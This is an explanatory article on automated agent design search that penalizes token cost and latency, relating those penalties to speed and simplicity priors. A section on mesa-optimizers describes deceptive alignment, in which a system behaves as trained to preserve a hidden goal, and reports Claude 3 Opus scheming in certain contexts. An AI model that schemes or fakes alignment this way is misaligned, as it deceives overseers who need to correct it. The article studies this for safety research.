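# Token-cost and latency penalties in agent design search compared with speed and simplicity priors

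## Agent design search and the question about cost

Agent design search builds AI agents automatically. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To repair software or book a trip, it needs a program that feeds it instructions, carries out the commands it writes and determines when to stop. Engineers have mostly written such programs by hand. In a design search, a computer writes many versions of the program, tests each one on sample tasks and keeps whichever scores best.

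A growing number of agent design searches also penalize designs that are expensive or slow to run. The practical purpose is to save money and time, but the penalties also resemble an older idea from AI safety theory. Researchers in that field have argued for years about whether a preference for fast or short programs would make a learning process more or less likely to produce a system that deceives its developers.

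### What an agent design contains

An agent design, or harness, consists of the prompts, code, tools, memory and control rules around a language model. It does not include the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training that store what the model has learned, so two agents can have the same weights and differ in everything else.

For example, a user might ask a small coding agent for a function that sorts a list of dates. The agent's design sends the model a prompt with the request, then runs the draft that comes back against a few test cases. If a test fails, the design pastes the error message into a new prompt and asks for a revision. It stops after three failures. The design might fit in forty lines of code, but those lines determine whether the model is shown its mistakes, how many tries it gets, and whether anything checks the answer before the user receives it.

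*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides a design into four parts, and the little coding agent has all of them. Context and state management covers what the model sees of its earlier steps, here the pasted error message. Agent control covers the limit of three tries. The action interface turns the model's text into something a computer can execute and passes the output back in readable form. Verification and recovery covers the test run and the rule that sends a failed draft back for repair. A verification step is any part of a design that checks a candidate answer or action before the agent accepts it. Without the test run, the coding agent would still produce a function, faster and more cheaply, but the function would sometimes be wrong.

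An agent's design can greatly affect both its performance and its running costs. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, cite a sixfold performance gap on a single benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) from changing the harness around a fixed model. Shah and Kathrotia report that the amount of text processed per solved task varies by up to about tenfold between harnesses.

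### One turn of a design search

Suppose a search starts from the coding agent above. A meta-agent, the model that writes or edits candidate designs, reads the current program and perhaps some records of its failures. It proposes a change, such as asking the model to list awkward inputs before writing code. The search then runs the new version on a batch of sample tasks with known answers and scores it, most simply by the share of tasks it solves. It stores the design with its score, selects which designs the meta-agent will build on next, and repeats the process. The weights of the model inside the agent stay fixed throughout.

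*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) presents an early example, Meta Agent Search, which builds a growing archive of agent designs. The archive can start with a handful of known hand-made designs. In each round, a meta-agent reads the archive, describes a new design in words, writes it as code and reviews its own proposal twice for novelty. The search tests the design on validation tasks, and the meta-agent can try up to five times to repair code that crashes. The design then enters the archive with its score. The resulting designs beat hand-made ones by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading-comprehension benchmark and by 14.4 percentage points on multilingual math problems.

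The archive may have contributed less to this than it first appeared. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, reran the procedure on four benchmarks and varied what the meta-agent could see. The best starting design averaged 49.0 on held-out questions. Searches that showed the meta-agent every earlier design reached 52.2, while those that showed it only the seven starting designs reached 55.9. The search helped, but the meta-agent learned little from its own history, at least when shown it in that form.

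*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead arranges its search history as a tree in which every node is a complete agent design, written as code, and every branch is an edit. The tree begins with a nearly blank template. In each round, the search draws at random from the best designs so far plus the original template. A fifth of the probability is spread evenly over these candidates and the rest favors higher scores, so lower-scoring candidates keep some chance of being chosen. A language model then edits the chosen design, using a record of which earlier edits to that design helped and which hurt. The search runs the new version five times on the validation tasks, saves the result, and adds the edit's effect to the parent design's record. It stops after 20 rounds, or sooner if scores stall.

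AFlow also supplies ready-made building blocks, including one that tests code and one that reviews and revises an answer. Review steps don't always help. In one run on grade-school math problems, the search devised a review step that changed finished answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell. But an AFlow run in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), which cost about 44 US dollars, ended with a design that drafts an answer, refines it and then verifies it.

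By 2026 the meta-agent had become a full coding agent. In Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness, the proposer searches a folder containing the source code, scores and complete execution records of every earlier candidate, much as a programmer would. In the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files per round. A typical run tries about 60 designs over 20 rounds, and the proposer never sees results from the final test set. Lee and colleagues think the approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents got good enough. Shah and Kathrotia compare more than a dozen similar searches and describe their common loop as diagnosing failures, proposing edits, validating them and deploying those that pass.

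### Token cost and latency

Language models process text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. The token cost of a design is the price of all the text it sends to and receives from its models on a task. When the coding agent asks for a revision, it resends the original request with the failed draft and the error message, so a third attempt tends to cost more than a first.

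Latency is the wall-clock time from the start of a task to its completion. It often rises with token cost, but not always. An agent that requests five drafts at once uses tokens for all five but waits only about as long as the slowest one takes. A slow test suite may add ten minutes and almost no tokens.

Developers charge for these things because the bill comes back with every task. A search that looks only at accuracy has no reason to stop adding calls to the model, and the designs it finds tend to be expensive. El and colleagues found that the agents their searches produced cost more per question, on average, than the hand-made ones the searches started from. They then asked how much use would justify the expense. If the search itself costs *C*₀ and the finished design costs *c* per question, then *n* questions cost

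*C*₀ + *n* · *c*.

A design with accuracy *a* gives about *n* · *a* correct answers for that money. As *n* grows, the one-time fee per answer approaches zero and the cost per correct answer approaches *c*/*a*. A design that is a little more accurate but much more expensive to run therefore never becomes cheaper per correct answer than the one it replaced, however many questions it handles. The best searched designs broke even at around 15,000 questions on two of the four benchmarks and never broke even on the other two.

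Latency is also worth penalizing because people are waiting for an answer, and neither a token penalty nor a latency penalty has to reduce quality. In Lee and colleagues' text-classification experiments, the design found by search averaged 48.6 percent accuracy with about 11,400 tokens of added context, compared with 40.9 percent and about 50,800 tokens for the best hand-made competitor. Designs that use fewer tokens can be more accurate because much of what a poorly designed agent feeds its model is clutter.

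The early searches mostly considered cost only afterwards. Hu and colleagues named cost, latency and safety as objectives that a search could pursue, but their own search maximized performance alone. Zhang and colleagues tracked token use to plot it against accuracy, and some of their designs let a small model beat GPT-4o, then a much larger and more expensive model, at 4.55 percent of its running cost. Later searches use cost to select designs. A cost penalty is any term or rule in a search objective that makes a design score worse for using more tokens, money or time. It can be a subtraction from the score, a hard cap on spending, or selection based on a Pareto frontier. A design is on the frontier if no other design is at least as good on both quality and cost and better on at least one.

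### Mesa-optimizers and deceptive alignment

The safety argument originally concerned training, the process that sets a model's weights. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in very well, because its designer did all the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that do well on the training tasks. It might find weights that make the model an optimizer too, since a system that plans can handle situations it has never met. Such a learned optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek prefix that Hubinger glosses as "below", the opposite of "meta".

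A trained model's objective need not match the one it was selected on. Hubinger gave an example on the podcast AXRP in which developers train a model on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit, and reward it for getting out. Then they put it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A model that learned to seek the exit and a model that learned to seek green arrows behave identically in every training maze and differ only in the larger ones.

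The arrow-seeker in that story is mistaken about what its developers want. In deceptive alignment, or scheming, the system knows that its goal differs from theirs and behaves as intended during training so that it can keep that goal and pursue it later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B as many times as possible over five rounds. Its trainers can modify it only after the first and second rounds. If it goes to B in the first round, training replaces its goal and it reaches B once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and reaches B three times. The strategy requires an agent that has a goal that extends past the next modification, knows what its training selects for, and expects that selection to end.

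All this was hypothetical in 2019. By December 2025, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* could cite a real example. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rarely schemed in general, but it did so in certain contexts for the sake of animal welfare or its own long-run harmlessness.

A skilled schemer and an honest system look the same in training, a point central to Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Which one training produces must therefore depend on some other bias in the training process. The two most discussed candidates are a simplicity prior, which favors programs with short descriptions alone, and a speed prior, which favors programs with short running times, usually together with short descriptions.

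A speed prior may discourage scheming because scheming requires extra thinking. A schemer has to work out that obedience serves its real goal, and what obedience consists of, before it can start the task, whereas an honest system can start straight away. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* builds on this difference to argue that enough pressure toward speed would favor the honest program. A simplicity prior may instead encourage scheming, because a schemer can have a very simple goal and reason its way to everything else, while an honest system needs space to store some description of what its developers want. Hubinger and colleagues also suspected that pressure for short descriptions would favor mesa-optimizers in the first place, since a general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of turns through a complicated one. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith weighs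 both effects and guesses that the speed disadvantage is larger, but he thinks either could disappear in the noise of real training.

### From priors to agent designs

It is unclear whether a cost penalty on agent designs acts enough like a speed or simplicity prior for the conclusions about deception to carry over. Design search does cover actual programs, which differ in length and running time, and a token charge falls hardest on those that make their models read and write the most. But the model inside the agent stays frozen, so any goals it has were there before the search began. The charge also depends on a bill measured after a design has run, while a prior weights a program before any evidence comes in. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* separates selection on behavior from the prior over motivations even for ordinary training. Nobody appears to have tested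 directly whether cost-aware design search selects against deception, so the case for or against it rests mainly on derivation and evidence from related settings.

A more everyday worry is that penalizing token use and latency may remove verification from the designs that survive the search. In the coding agent, the test run takes time on every task, uses tokens whenever the model has to read the results, and changes nothing when the first draft was right. If the search deletes the test run, the savings show up in the score immediately, but the loss shows up only if the sample tasks include enough faulty drafts that the tests would have caught.

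## How token cost and latency enter the search objective

A search may delete the coding agent's test run, depending on how its objective trades accuracy for money. Suppose it finds two designs. Design A runs the tests and revises failed drafts, and it solves 80 percent of the sample tasks at 5 cents each. Design B returns the first draft and solves 74 percent at 1 cent each. A search that scores only accuracy picks A. If the objective also penalizes cost, the choice depends on the form of the penalty and on numbers the developer sets in advance.

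### Weighted sums

The simplest penalty subtracts cost from accuracy. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes a search called OneFlow, which looks for the design *W* with the highest value of

α · *P*(*W*) − β · *C*(*W*).

Here *P* is performance on validation tasks, *C* is cost, and α and β are weights. OneFlow searches a tree of designs much as AFlow does, and it uses this score to shortlist designs to build on and to choose the one it returns. It also splits the meta-agent into two models, one that proposes changes meant to raise performance and one that revises them to save money. The second model's instructions therefore also push each new design toward lower cost before the search tests it.

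The ranking depends only on the ratio β/α, which is the number of correct answers the developer would give up to save a dollar. Design A solves 0.06 more tasks per attempt than B and costs $0.04 more, so the two tie when the ratio is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5 correct answers per dollar. At a ratio of 1, A scores 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 and B scores 0.73. At a ratio of 2, A falls to 0.70 and B to 0.72. The search therefore keeps the test run if an extra correct answer is worth more than about 67 cents.

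Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, put a price on time as well. Their agent edits its own code, and the best version so far writes the next one. They rank versions by

*U* = 0.5 · *p* + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, *c*/$10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, *t*/300 s)),

where *p* is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, *c* the cost per problem and *t* the time per problem. A run that reaches 300 seconds is cut off and loses half its utility. With these weights, one percentage point of accuracy is worth 20 cents or 6 seconds. Half of the formula's weight goes to cost and time, which sounds severe, but A's extra 4 cents would lower its utility by only 0.001. It would beat B unless it took about 35 seconds longer per task.

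### A free allowance with a charge above it

Borthwick (2026), in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, charges only for spending above a target. The developer sets a price per task, τ, often the price of a competing agent. Borthwick's search, RoboPhD, then tests three designs per round on a fresh batch of *n* tasks and gives each the score

*S* = (100/*n*) · [Σ*q*ᵢ − max(0, (*c̄* − τ)/λ)],

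where *q*ᵢ is the quality of answer *i* from 0 to 1 and *c̄* is the average cost per task. Borthwick calls λ the overage per error. It is the average overspend that costs a design as much as one wrong answer in the batch.

In a batch of 20, A solves 16 tasks and B solves 14.8 on average. If the allowance τ is $0.06, both designs stay within it and A wins by 80 to 74. If τ is $0.02 and λ is $0.002, A overspends by 3 cents, which counts as 15 wrong answers and lowers its score to 5, while B still scores 74. The penalty rate is zero below the allowance. Above it, the formula is a weighted sum with a rate of 1/(*n*λ), here 25 correct answers per dollar, which is well above the rate of 1.5 at which A and B tie.

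λ determines whether τ works as a limit. In an early run with λ at a third of τ, the search produced an agent that cost 14 percent more than τ, because the extra accuracy outweighed the penalty. Borthwick later settled on a tenth of τ and reported that none of the 23 runs with λ at or below that level ended with an agent over its target. This setting could still allow a small overrun, since design A would beat B at any target above about 4.5 cents and exceed that target by up to 12 percent.

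Some earlier systems penalized each task that went over a budget. RoboPhD averages cost over the batch, so an agent can spend heavily on a hard problem if it saves on easy ones. A slow or wordy design incurs no penalty while the average stays under the budget τ. Borthwick worried that language models would favor frugality anyway, so the instructions tell the meta-agent that its primary goal is the score. One meta-agent found that its early agents used about 1.5 percent of the allowance and wrote that "accuracy is the only lever." In the four runs that Borthwick tracked in detail, cost per task rose at every stage measured.

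### A quality floor

A developer can also fix the acceptable quality and let the search minimize cost. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessMinusMinus*, set the objective

minimize *C*(*h*) subject to *Q*(*h*₀) − *Q*(*h*) ≤ ε,

where *h*₀ is the original harness, *h* the new one, *Q* the benchmark score and ε the loss the developer will tolerate. If A is the original and ε is zero, the search must reject B. If ε is 0.06, B qualifies and wins. Accuracy has no price inside the tolerance, so B would win even if it saved a hundredth of a cent.

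Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Pro*, use the pass rate of the starting design as a floor but keep weighing quality above it. Their search drops every design below the floor and every design that another one dominates. From the rest it picks up to three to develop further: a cost-focused "lite" design, a balanced "medium" one and a performance-focused "heavy" one. Each pick minimizes

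*J* = α · *x*² + β · *y*².

Here *x* is the design's distance from the best pass rate in the group and *y* its distance from the lowest cost, both as fractions of the group's range. If A and B are the only survivors, A has *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, and B has the reverse. The lowest score wins, so the search picks A whenever α is larger than β, whether A costs 5 cents or 5 dollars. Squaring the distances favors compromises. With equal weights of 1, a third design that solved 78 percent of tasks at 2 cents would score about 0.17, compared with 1 for both A and B.

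A quality floor protects only the quality that the search can measure, so a design can meet it despite errors that its tests miss. Pan and colleagues give their search no official tests or reference solutions, so a language model writes tests from the task descriptions and records of the starting design's runs. In a preliminary experiment, these tests caught 83.3 percent of failures, compared with 41.7 percent when a model judged the work directly.

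### Pareto sets

A search can postpone choosing an exchange rate between accuracy and cost by keeping the whole Pareto frontier. Both A and B stay on it, since neither is better on both measures. Lee and colleagues take this approach in Meta-Harness, but they let the meta-agent build on any earlier design, including those no longer on the frontier.

*Syftr* (Conway, Dey and colleagues, 2025) searches for the frontier between accuracy and cost among systems that look up documents and pass them to a language model. A statistical model chooses which configuration to try next, and the search stops testing clearly inferior configurations. The search found designs that cost on average a ninth as much as the most accurate ones on the frontier and kept most of their accuracy.

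A design that does almost nothing may stay on the frontier because it costs almost nothing. *Faster, Cheaper, Better* (2025) avoids this by setting a minimum standard. Its search tunes similar document systems for cost, latency and two quality scores, which it calls safety and alignment. A design counts toward the search's progress only if it costs less than $2,000 per million queries, answers within 20 seconds and scores above 50 out of 100 on both quality measures. A system that retrieves no documents therefore gets no credit for being cheap.

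*ParetoSaddler* (Qian, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats the weighted sum, the floor and the Pareto set as three ways for a developer to state a preference, and argues that the search should apply that preference only at the end. An agent may use few tokens because it gives up early, and a change that fixes this will raise its cost along with its accuracy. If the search rejects the change for exceeding a budget, it cannot later trim the waste from the repaired agent.

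The search therefore promotes a change if accuracy rises and cost does not rise beyond a set margin, or if cost falls and accuracy does not fall beyond another margin. Removing the test run from design A gives design B, which costs 80 percent less and is 6 points less accurate, so an accuracy margin of 6 points would allow the removal. Restoring the test run would require a very loose cost margin, because the rule measures cost relative to the parent design, and going from B back to A raises cost by 400 percent.

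Random variation also makes these comparisons unreliable. When Qian and colleagues ran the same agent six times on each of 20 tasks, the standard deviation within a task averaged 18.8 percent of the mean for quality and 25.6 percent for cost. ParetoSaddler repeats each test, resamples the results many times and promotes a change only if a large enough share of the resamples supports it.

### A separate choice for each task

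Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, drop the assumption that one design should handle every task. Their system, MaAS, trains a small network that reads a query *q* and assembles a design *G* for it from ready-made blocks. The network maximizes the average of

*U*(*G*; *q*, *a*) − λ · *C*(*G*; *q*),

where *a* is the correct answer, *U* the design's performance and λ the weight on cost. One of the blocks is an early exit, which lets the network stop after very little work.

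During training, MaAS samples several designs for the same query and shifts probability toward those with a high value of

*m*ₖ = *p*ₖ/Σ*p*ᵢ − λ · *C*ₖ/Σ*C*ᵢ.

This is design *k*'s share of the success minus λ times its share of the cost. If A and B both solve a query, they split the success equally but A accounts for five sixths of the cost, so B gains. If only A solves it, A gains unless λ is large.

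Suppose A solves everything B solves, plus another 6 percent of tasks. A perfect allocator would send only that 6 percent to A and the rest to B, solving 80 percent of tasks at an average of 0.06 × 5 + 0.94 × 1 = 1.24 cents. No real network predicts difficulty that well, but even a rough one could reserve the test run for queries that need it. On a competition math benchmark, MaAS cost a quarter as much per query as AFlow.

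### What the charge measures

The same design can look cheap or expensive depending on what goes into *C*. Borthwick's search chooses from nine models whose prices per token differ by about a factor of ten, so a design can cut its bill by switching models without processing any less text. Token prices also differ within one model. Providers can store the results of processing the start of a prompt and charge less when the next prompt begins with the same text. Qian and colleagues add up the bill over all of a design's model calls as

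*c* = Σ (ρ₁ · fresh input + ρ₂ · cached input + ρ₃ · output),

with a separate price ρ for each kind of token. Pan and colleagues use the same three categories. Jiang and colleagues instead count every input and output token equally, even if it was cached.

Ranking designs by token count can give a different order from ranking them by price. Suppose one design sends 10,000 fresh tokens and another sends 2,000 fresh tokens and 12,000 cached ones. The second sends 40 percent more tokens, but if cached tokens cost a tenth as much as fresh ones, its input cost is only 32 percent of the first's. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* uses caching this way. One agent plays every role in a single conversation, so each step needs to process only the newly added text.

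Few searches penalize latency. Pan and colleagues measure it but leave it out of their objective because response times vary with server load and network conditions. Their cheaper designs usually finished sooner. One exception was the lite design for GPT-5.5 on a benchmark that requires agents to reconstruct whole programs. It cost 18 percent less than the unmodified agent but took 47 percent longer.

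*Optimize Once, Execute Fast* (2026) presents a search, LAWA, that does optimize latency. It represents a design as a graph of model calls, with an arrow wherever one call needs another's output. If calls start as soon as their inputs are ready, the total time is that of the slowest chain from start to finish:

*T*(*G*) = max over all chains of Σ*t*ₖ,

where *t*ₖ is the time for call *k*. LAWA minimizes *T* on the condition that performance stays at least as high as the starting design's. It estimates each *t*ₖ once, from calibration runs, for example as the response time that 95 percent of calls stay under. This keeps moment-to-moment fluctuations out of the search. In each round LAWA edits the graph, discards versions that a trained predictor expects to perform worse than the original, and keeps the fastest of the rest. Its designs had the shortest running times on six of seven benchmarks.

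Suppose a design requests three drafts at once, which take 8, 10 and 12 seconds, and then spends 5 seconds checking them, for a total of 17 seconds. Removing the 8-second draft saves tokens but no time, while removing the check saves 5 seconds. A latency penalty therefore falls on steps that have to wait for others, such as checks. LAWA can also remove the arrow between two calls so that they run in parallel. If it removed the arrows from the drafts to the check, the check would run without seeing any drafts, and only the predicted loss of performance would count against the edit.

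| System | Source | Token or money charge | Latency charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneFlow | *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* | Dollars for input and output tokens | None |
| Self-improving coding agent | Robeyns and colleagues | Dollars per problem, up to $10 | Seconds per problem, up to 300 |
| RoboPhD | Borthwick | Dollars for the agent's model calls above τ | None, but a time limit per task |
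| HarnessMinusMinus | Jiang and colleagues | Number of input and output tokens, including cached input | None |
| Harness Pro | Pan and colleagues | Dollars for fresh input, cached input and output | None, though the search records it |
| Meta-Harness | Lee and colleagues | Number of tokens added to the model's input | None |
| Syftr | Conway and colleagues | Running cost | None |
| *Faster, Cheaper, Better* | *Faster, Cheaper, Better* | Dollars per million queries | Seconds per query |
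| ParetoSaddler | Qian and colleagues | Dollars for fresh input, cached input and output | None |
| MaAS | Zhang and colleagues | Token cost per query | None |
| LAWA | *Optimize Once, Execute Fast* | None | Time of the slowest chain of calls |

### The cost of the search itself

All of these penalties concern the cost of running a design, and the search for that design adds its own cost. A 15-round run of Robeyns and colleagues' agent cost about $7,000, and Borthwick's runs cost between $34 and $368. *Hyperagents* (2026) estimates that 100 rounds of its self-modifying agent use about 83.6 million tokens, of which 33 million go to writing the modifications and the rest to testing them. Jiang and colleagues report the search cost separately and spread it over the tasks the finished design will handle.

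If a search starts with A and finds B, it saves 4 cents per task. A $368 search would pay for itself after 9,200 tasks and a $7,000 search after 175,000, provided the developer accepts B's lower accuracy. If the search starts with B and finds A, whether it pays for itself depends on what a correct answer is worth. A costs 6.25 cents per correct answer and B about 1.35 cents, so A never breaks even by the measure El and colleagues use. But that measure leaves out the value of the additional tasks A solves. If each correct answer is worth a dollar, A adds 6 cents of value per task for an extra 4 cents, and a $200 search pays for itself after 10,000 tasks.

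El and colleagues' break-even point of about 15,000 questions applied to a reading-comprehension benchmark and a general-knowledge one, and only to searches that gave the meta-agent just the starting designs. Searches that gave it every earlier design did not break even on any of the four benchmarks. These searches cost more to run and produced the most expensive agents on average. The meta-agent's prompt grew with every round, so each new design cost more than the last, and the total design cost grew roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

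Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-UCT*, build the cost of searching into the search. Their method explores a tree of designs and chooses the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + exploration bonus − γ · *b*,

where *Q* is the average quality found on that branch, the bonus favors branches with few tests so far, *b* is the predicted cost of the next full test there and γ is the weight on that cost. The search saves intermediate results, so a branch becomes cheaper to test once some of its steps have run. On a question-answering benchmark, with a budget of 32 million weighted tokens, the method reached a score of 69.57, compared with 68.01 for the same search without the cost term.

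This penalty affects only which design the search tests next. The search may first test an expensive design later, but it doesn't lower the design's quality score because of cost. In the version that Li and colleagues analyze mathematically, the penalty on a design disappears once the search has saved all of that design's steps. The search then judges the design on quality alone, regardless of how much it would cost to run for users.

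## Speed priors, simplicity priors and the penalties that match them

In Bayesian reasoning, a prior can count against some hypotheses the way a cost penalty counts against some designs. The prior is the probability a reasoner gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. The reasoner multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the hypothesis with the highest product is the most probable. In simplicity and speed priors, the hypotheses are computer programs.

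### The Solomonoff prior

Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, points out that 250 fits too, because the formula *n*⁵ − 5*n*⁴ − 15*n*³ + 125*n*² − 224*n* + 120 gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 250. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of data, so a predictor needs a way to rank them.

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, ranked them by program length. A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program written as a string of zeros and ones. If someone feeds it coin flips, the chance of hitting on a particular program *p* of ℓ(*p*) bits is 2^(−ℓ(*p*)). The Solomonoff prior of a data string *x* is the total chance that the machine prints something beginning with *x*:

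*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

A 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, and each additional bit halves that weight. "Add 2 each time" takes fewer bits to write than a polynomial with six coefficients, so 10 gets more weight than 250 as the next number.

Program length depends on the machine that runs the program. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, notes that lengths on two universal machines differ by at most a constant, but this constant can be as large as the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. A difference of a few bits between two programs may therefore reflect only the choice of machine.

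The Solomonoff prior also ignores running time. A 20-bit program has the same weight whether it takes a second or a billion years to print *x*. Nobody can compute the prior exactly, because no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever print *x*.

### Levin's Kt complexity

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that counts time as well as length:

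*Kt*(*x*) = min [ℓ(*p*) + log₂ *t*(*p*, *x*)], over all programs *p* that print *x*,

where *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps *p* takes to print *x*. A program of 20 bits that runs for 1,024 steps has a cost of 20 + 10 = 30 bits. If it ran for 2,048 steps, its cost would be 31.

The logarithm comes from a search method that tries all programs in phases. In phase *i*, the search runs every program of up to *i* bits, allowing 2^(*i*−ℓ) steps for a program of length ℓ. Phase 20 allows 32,768 steps for a 5-bit program and one step for a 20-bit program. A program finishes in the first phase whose number is at least its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Since each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, the whole search takes roughly 2^ℓ · *t* steps, and the logarithm of that is ℓ + log₂ *t*. Kt therefore measures the work needed to find and run a program that isn't known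 in advance.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, use this kind of bound to argue that AI agents should be penalized for the time they take. They conclude that if a task comes with a checker, a system with no time penalty can reach perfect accuracy by trying every possible answer, without learning anything. Knowledge speeds up the search by making a good method shorter to describe, and each bit saved halves the search.

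### Schmidhuber's speed prior

Schmidhuber introduced the speed prior in 2000 and published it separately in 2002. It is based on the postulate that the total probability of all data that cannot be computed within time *t* is inversely proportional to *t*. His procedure for sampling from the prior tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if that takes *i* tosses, allows the machine 2^*i* steps. Whenever the program needs another bit of input, the procedure supplies it with a coin toss and halves the remaining time. As a result, doubling the computation time halves the probability.

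Each bit of program length counts twice here. It halves the chance of drawing that particular program, and it also halves the time the program has left. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that, up to a constant factor, the speed prior equals

*S*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−2ℓ(*p*)) / *t*(*p*, *x*).

They proposed a variant that counts length once, which turns the cost inside Kt directly into a prior:

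*S*ₖₜ(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) / *t*(*p*, *x*).

Suppose two programs print the same data. One is 20 bits long and runs for 2²⁰ (about a million) steps. The other is 30 bits long and runs for 2⁸ (256) steps.

| Prior | Weight of the short, slow program | Weight of the long, fast program | Favored program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ | Short and slow, by 1,024 to 1 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁸ | Short and slow, by 256 to 1 |
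| *S*ₖₜ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻³⁸ | Long and fast, by 4 to 1 |

Saving one bit of program length offsets a doubling of running time under *S*ₖₜ and a quadrupling under Schmidhuber's speed prior. Schmidhuber's prior can therefore favor a program that is ten bits shorter but 4,096 times slower. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* does not specify the trade-off between speed and simplicity, but its argument depends on that trade-off falling in the right range.

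Both speed priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but neither is practical. Filan and colleagues show that approximating *S*ₖₜ takes at most doubly exponential time in the length of the data, and that no polynomial-time method exists. If one did, a polynomial-time program could use it to generate a sequence in which each symbol is the symbol to which *S*ₖₜ assigns the lower probability. *S*ₖₜ would then predict every symbol wrongly, even though it should learn to predict any sequence generated in polynomial time with few errors.

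Schmidhuber devised the speed prior for prediction. In the 2000 paper, he applied it mainly to physics, asking which program is likely to be computing the universe, if one is. One consequence was that short futures are more probable than long ones. Writers on AI alignment later adopted the idea and often use "speed prior" for any preference for programs that finish quickly, without Schmidhuber's formula.

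### Circuit size and circuit depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that compute AND, OR and NOT. *Power from Random Strings* (Allender, Buhrman and colleagues, 2005) defines a circuit's size as its number of connections, while other definitions count gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

A circuit that checks whether eight bits are all 1, using AND gates with two inputs each, needs seven gates and 14 connections. If the gates form a chain, with each passing its result to the next, the circuit is seven gates deep. If they form a tree, with four gates checking pairs of bits, two combining those results and one producing the final answer, it is three gates deep. Size measures the total computation, and depth measures how long it takes when independent parts run at the same time, so a token bill is loosely like size and latency is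 loosely like depth.

Circuit size also covers some of what program length measures. A circuit has no loops, so converting a program into one means laying out both its stored information and its repeated steps as gates and wires. Allender and colleagues make this precise with a measure called KT, which adds program length to running time rather than to its logarithm. They treat a string as a table of a function's outputs and count the time needed to compute any single entry. The string's KT and the size of the function's smallest circuit are then polynomially related, meaning that each is bounded by a polynomial in the other.

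*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* considers circuit size and circuit depth as possible priors for neural networks, alongside program length and running time. Penalizing size would favor networks that do little total computation, while penalizing depth would favor those with few sequential steps.

### When a penalty is equivalent to a prior

Suppose a search picks the design *d* with the highest value of *S*(*d*) − β · *C*(*d*), where *S* is its score, *C* its cost and β the weight on cost. Now give each design a prior weight of 2^(−β*C*(*d*)) and a likelihood of 2^(*S*(*d*)). Their product is

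2^(−β*C*(*d*)) · 2^(*S*(*d*)) = 2^(*S*(*d*) − β*C*(*d*)).

Since 2^*y* rises with *y*, the design with the highest product is also the one with the highest penalized score. Subtracting a cost therefore has the same effect as using a prior that falls exponentially with that cost. Conversely, a prior *w*(*d*) is equivalent to a penalty of −log₂ *w*(*d*).

Design A runs the tests and design B doesn't. On 100 tasks, A solves 80 for $5 and B solves 74 for $1. If a dollar is worth one correct answer, A has 1/16 of B's prior weight but 2⁶ = 64 times its likelihood, so A's posterior weight is four times B's. If a dollar is worth two correct answers, A has 1/256 of B's prior weight and the same likelihood advantage, so B's posterior weight is four times A's. The weighted sum gave the same winners at these rates.

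In this example, each correct answer doubles the likelihood compared with a wrong one. This is an ordinary likelihood if the tasks are yes-or-no questions and the reasoner assumes that a design answers correctly with probability 2/3, because a right answer then multiplies the likelihood by 2/3 and a wrong one by 1/3. For other kinds of score, the exponent is a convention, and the rule only resembles Bayesian inference. The equivalence also applies only to choosing the best-scoring design. A design search usually deploys a single design, whereas a Bayesian predictor averages over all the programs that remain plausible, so many long programs that agree can outweigh a short one.

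Some penalties used in design search correspond to simple priors. A hard spending cap corresponds to a prior that gives zero weight to any design above the cap. Borthwick's free allowance corresponds to a prior that is flat up to the target price and then halves each time the average overspend grows by λ, the overspend that is penalized as much as one wrong answer.

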